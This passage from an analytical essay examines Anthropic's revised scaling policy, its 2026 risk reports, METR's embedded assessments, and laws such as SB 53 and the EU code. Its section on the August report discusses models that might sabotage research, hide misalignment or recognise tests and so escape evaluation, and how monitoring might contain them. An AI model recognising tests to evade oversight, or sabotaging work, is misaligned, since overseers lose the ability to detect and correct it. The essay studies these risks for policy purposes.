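| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | Make the same argument for well-funded teams with expert staff |
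| Being able to sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Describe the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring in risk reports | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automating or dramatically accelerating research | Research stronger security, log all critical AI development and publish externally reviewed risk reports | Make a strong argument covering state-backed attackers, the company's own insiders and the models themselves |

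The two lists differ most in the last row. The recommendation would require a developer to show that even its chief executive could not misuse the models. It would probably also require RAND's security level SL4, one below the level that RAND considers impossible at present. Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold consists largely of research projects, records and assessments.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal from February 2026 was to find more serious jailbreaks with its own methods than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on October 6, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run since April. So a goal without a penalty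 can still produce results, at least when the company wants the work done anyway.

### What became of the commitment to pause

The original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, the company has promised to delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

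- If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

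Neither promise applies in a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, which may be the most likely case and is probably the most dangerous. Anthropic would then only "strongly consider" a pause. In April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, and in November it paused general releases of new advanced models.

### What a risk report must contain

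Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research. Anthropic must include in the report any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses these significantly greater risks.

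For each threat, the company must state the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose much of the risk anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board and whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic.

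Anthropic must obtain an external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. Since April, the trust can also request a review and must approve the reviewers. Reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report and have 30 days to comment publicly. They receive it up to a week after the board does, so the company may decide before they finish.

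### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second report of 2026 on August 14, covering its models up to July 15. The part on misaligned AI builds its conclusion from eight numbered claims, which appear in the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The first six make up most of the argument:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
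3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally and has gone unnoticed is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
5. Monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in the second and fourth claims.
6. They would be somewhat likely to prevent one from the kind in the third.

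The third claim rests on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the way Anthropic trained these models, and tests of their alignment. From each line alone, Anthropic concludes that misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but it judges general misalignment "very unlikely" overall.

This is reasonable if the lines of evidence fail for different reasons. Suppose two checks each miss a hidden fault 20% of the time. If they are independent, both miss it 4% of the time, but if a model that recognises one as a test always recognises the other, both miss it 20% of the time. Anthropic says in the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If so, several of the claims could be too optimistic at once.

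Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February. The most alarming disclosure was in the chapter on biological weapons. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that a setting meant for internal use had switched off the bioweapon filters for people whom outside vendors hired to give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access between May 2025 and April 2026. The same setting stopped the logging that would have revealed the problem.

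Anthropic later had a model search all the messages these people had sent. Of the 1,197 conversations it flagged as high-risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, leaving 62 others.

A cut-off score could not have revealed this gap. Anthropic had already decided that its strongest models needed ASL-3 safeguards, so the rule had worked and the fault was in how the company applied them. A report on overall risk gives a developer a reason to look for such faults and a place to disclose them, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone finds them in time. In this case, the filters stayed off for more than a month after the first report in February.

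### Why Anthropic made the change

Anthropic's main argument is that total risk could rise if a careful developer keeps its promise to pause while others continue. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the strongest models.

Anthropic had also found its thresholds too ambiguous to persuade others to act, and it expected that no single company could implement the safeguards for higher levels. It considered defining those safeguards so that it could easily comply, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It preferred to admit that it could not promise to implement them on its own.

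These reasons support different parts of the change. Ambiguous tests are a good reason to stop relying on cut-off scores, but only the argument about competition supports weakening the promise to pause when safeguards are inadequate. Someone who thinks a pause by a leading company would put pressure on the others could therefore accept the risk reports and still want the old promise back.

### Does a written argument bind the developer?

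A rule fixed in advance lets people see exactly when a developer breaks it. After a year under its first policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer the policy called for. Outsiders would struggle to identify a breach so precisely if a developer had promised only to make a "strong argument".

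The developer also judges its own argument. A reviewer who finds the reasoning poor can say so publicly but cannot stop a release. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside check of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the check does not cover whether its conclusions were right.

The remaining thresholds can also change, as the one for automated AI research has. In February 2026, a model would have crossed it if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity was not enough. On July 8, it added that a constant or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

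If a chip shortage halved the pace of progress and AI tools then doubled it, the pace would return to where it started and the threshold would not be met, even though half the progress depended on AI. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady pace may continue without accelerating. The definition is defensible, but the company adopted it a week before it assessed its models for the August report.

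METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. This matters because the external reviews and the two promises to delay apply only to models that Anthropic itself judges to be over the threshold for automated research. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the company had activated part of its policy.

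Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave a personal reply to such criticism in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people, but pointed out that the policy had always allowed revisions. It also included a specific warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this view, the old commitments were less binding than many readers thought.

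That is true, but a developer that breaks or withdraws a clear promise has to do so in public, which gives it a reason to keep the promise even if it is not legally binding. A vague promise gives it less reason. The case for fixed capability thresholds is weaker, because a threshold constrains a developer only if someone can tell whether a model has crossed it.

### Limits on the risk itself

A developer could also make its written argument more binding by setting the acceptable risk in advance. A risk threshold limits the probability of a harm of a given size, such as "no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that cuts off water to 100,000 people". Unlike a capability threshold, a risk threshold also accounts for how many people would misuse the model and how well the safeguards work.

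The company with the practice networks might estimate the risk like this:

- 200 people a year try to use the model for such an attack.
- 2% of them get past the filters.
- 5% of those succeed in an attack they could not have carried out without the model.
- 1% of successful attacks cut off water to that many people.

The product is 0.002, or a 1 in 500 chance per year, which is twice the limit. If the company halved the share of attackers who get past its filters, it would meet the limit without any new test of the model's hacking ability.

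This estimate is very uncertain. If each of the four figures could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about nine. That gives a plausible range of about 1 in 4,500 to 1 in 56, and the limit of 1 in 1,000 is well inside it. A developer that wants to release the model could choose slightly lower figures at each step and get under the limit without any one assumption looking absurd.

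Saturation mainly affects the third figure. If the company can no longer tell how much the model helps an attacker, it could assume the worst and replace 5% with 100%. The estimated risk then rises to 4% a year, 40 times the limit, and to meet the limit the filters would have to let through only 0.05% of attackers. A company that uses risk thresholds therefore still needs capability tests, but it can calculate how good its safeguards must be without those tests.

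Such estimates can't be checked against experience either. Aviation regulators can set numerical limits because they have records of many millions of flights. Three years without an AI catastrophe would be compatible with an annual probability of up to 63% (at 95% confidence). Showing from the record alone that the probability was below 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the AI models would have changed many times by then.

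### Assessors inside the companies

It matters who makes the judgements that a written argument depends on. Anthropic gave METR increasing access during 2026, but the terms differed from one assessment to the next.

| Assessment | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment part of the August report, published October 20 | The internal version of the report | Veto publication or redact any part |
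| Assessment of how much AI speeds up research, published November 5 | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews, over 11 weeks | Redact non-public information |
| Embedded team of six, announced October 15 | Internal tools and information, on terms similar to an employee's | Require some redactions, but not veto publication |

In the first case, Anthropic made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). In the second, it made extensive redactions, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had affected them. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. More access did not give readers more evidence, because the most informative material was also the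 most valuable to competitors.

METR received no payment for the assessment other than free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Few organisations could do this at several companies at once, especially if each released a new model every few months.

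The embedded team has company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot block the team's findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and sets conditions for evaluators, such as holding no equity in the company they assess. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which was in early talks with Anthropic about a similar role, warned that access is not enough. She also wants expert evaluators and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

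OpenAI announced its own arrangements in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (which studies how models work internally). Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay matters more for a release decision than for a general review, because a warning published after the release can't affect the decision.

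Embedded assessors can find problems that no benchmark would show, such as disabled filters, and can check whether a company ran its tests properly. But they have the same saturated tests as the company, and neither arrangement gives them the power to stop a release.

### What the laws require

Anthropic says California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. None of the three sets a cut-off score.

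SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. Before releasing a new frontier model, which the law defines as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but it sets no numerical limit on the probability of one.

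If a test saturates, SB 53 lets the developer decide what to do next. The developer can change its thresholds or tests, but it must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to follow California's law closely, has similar requirements for frameworks but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report serious incidents.

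The European code comes closer to dealing with saturation. Developers that sign it agree to define levels of risk in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one level that their model has not reached. They must also use state-of-the-art tests and leave a safety margin for weaknesses in their assessments, such as poor elicitation. If the risk is unacceptable, they must act, for example by restricting or withholding the model. The code has no specific rule for saturated tests, but a developer that relied on one to clear a model would struggle to argue that its tests were state of the art or its margin adequate.

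These rules make it harder for a developer to ignore its own published framework. But they may not bind Anthropic to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary. The company addresses its legal duties in other documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework, so it could revise the policy without changing what the law requires of it.

### Amodei's proposal

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation that would go considerably further. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would also test the models, and embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

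Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports these measures but expects disputes over what to block, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle them. A regulator using a saturated test could not rule out danger any better than the developer could, but it would have less to gain from a release.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A regulator would only need to establish that the new model is stronger than the last one, which tests may still show after they can no longer rule out an ability. A company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none significant by itself.

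Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came 73 days apart, so a 14-day wait would take up about 19% of that gap, a 60-day wait would take up 82%, and a 90-day wait would be longer than the gap itself. With either of the longer waits, a company releasing models at that pace would do much of its research with the previous model.

In Lifland's model, a 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027, applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day version by about two weeks. Both figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and seek an international agreement, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström,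 2026) is harsher, comparing Anthropic to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

Both critics judge the wait as a way to slow AI down. It could also give assessors time to study a model before it helps build the next one, and even 14 days would be useful for that. But METR needed eleven weeks to assess Anthropic, which is about the middle of Amodei's proposed range.
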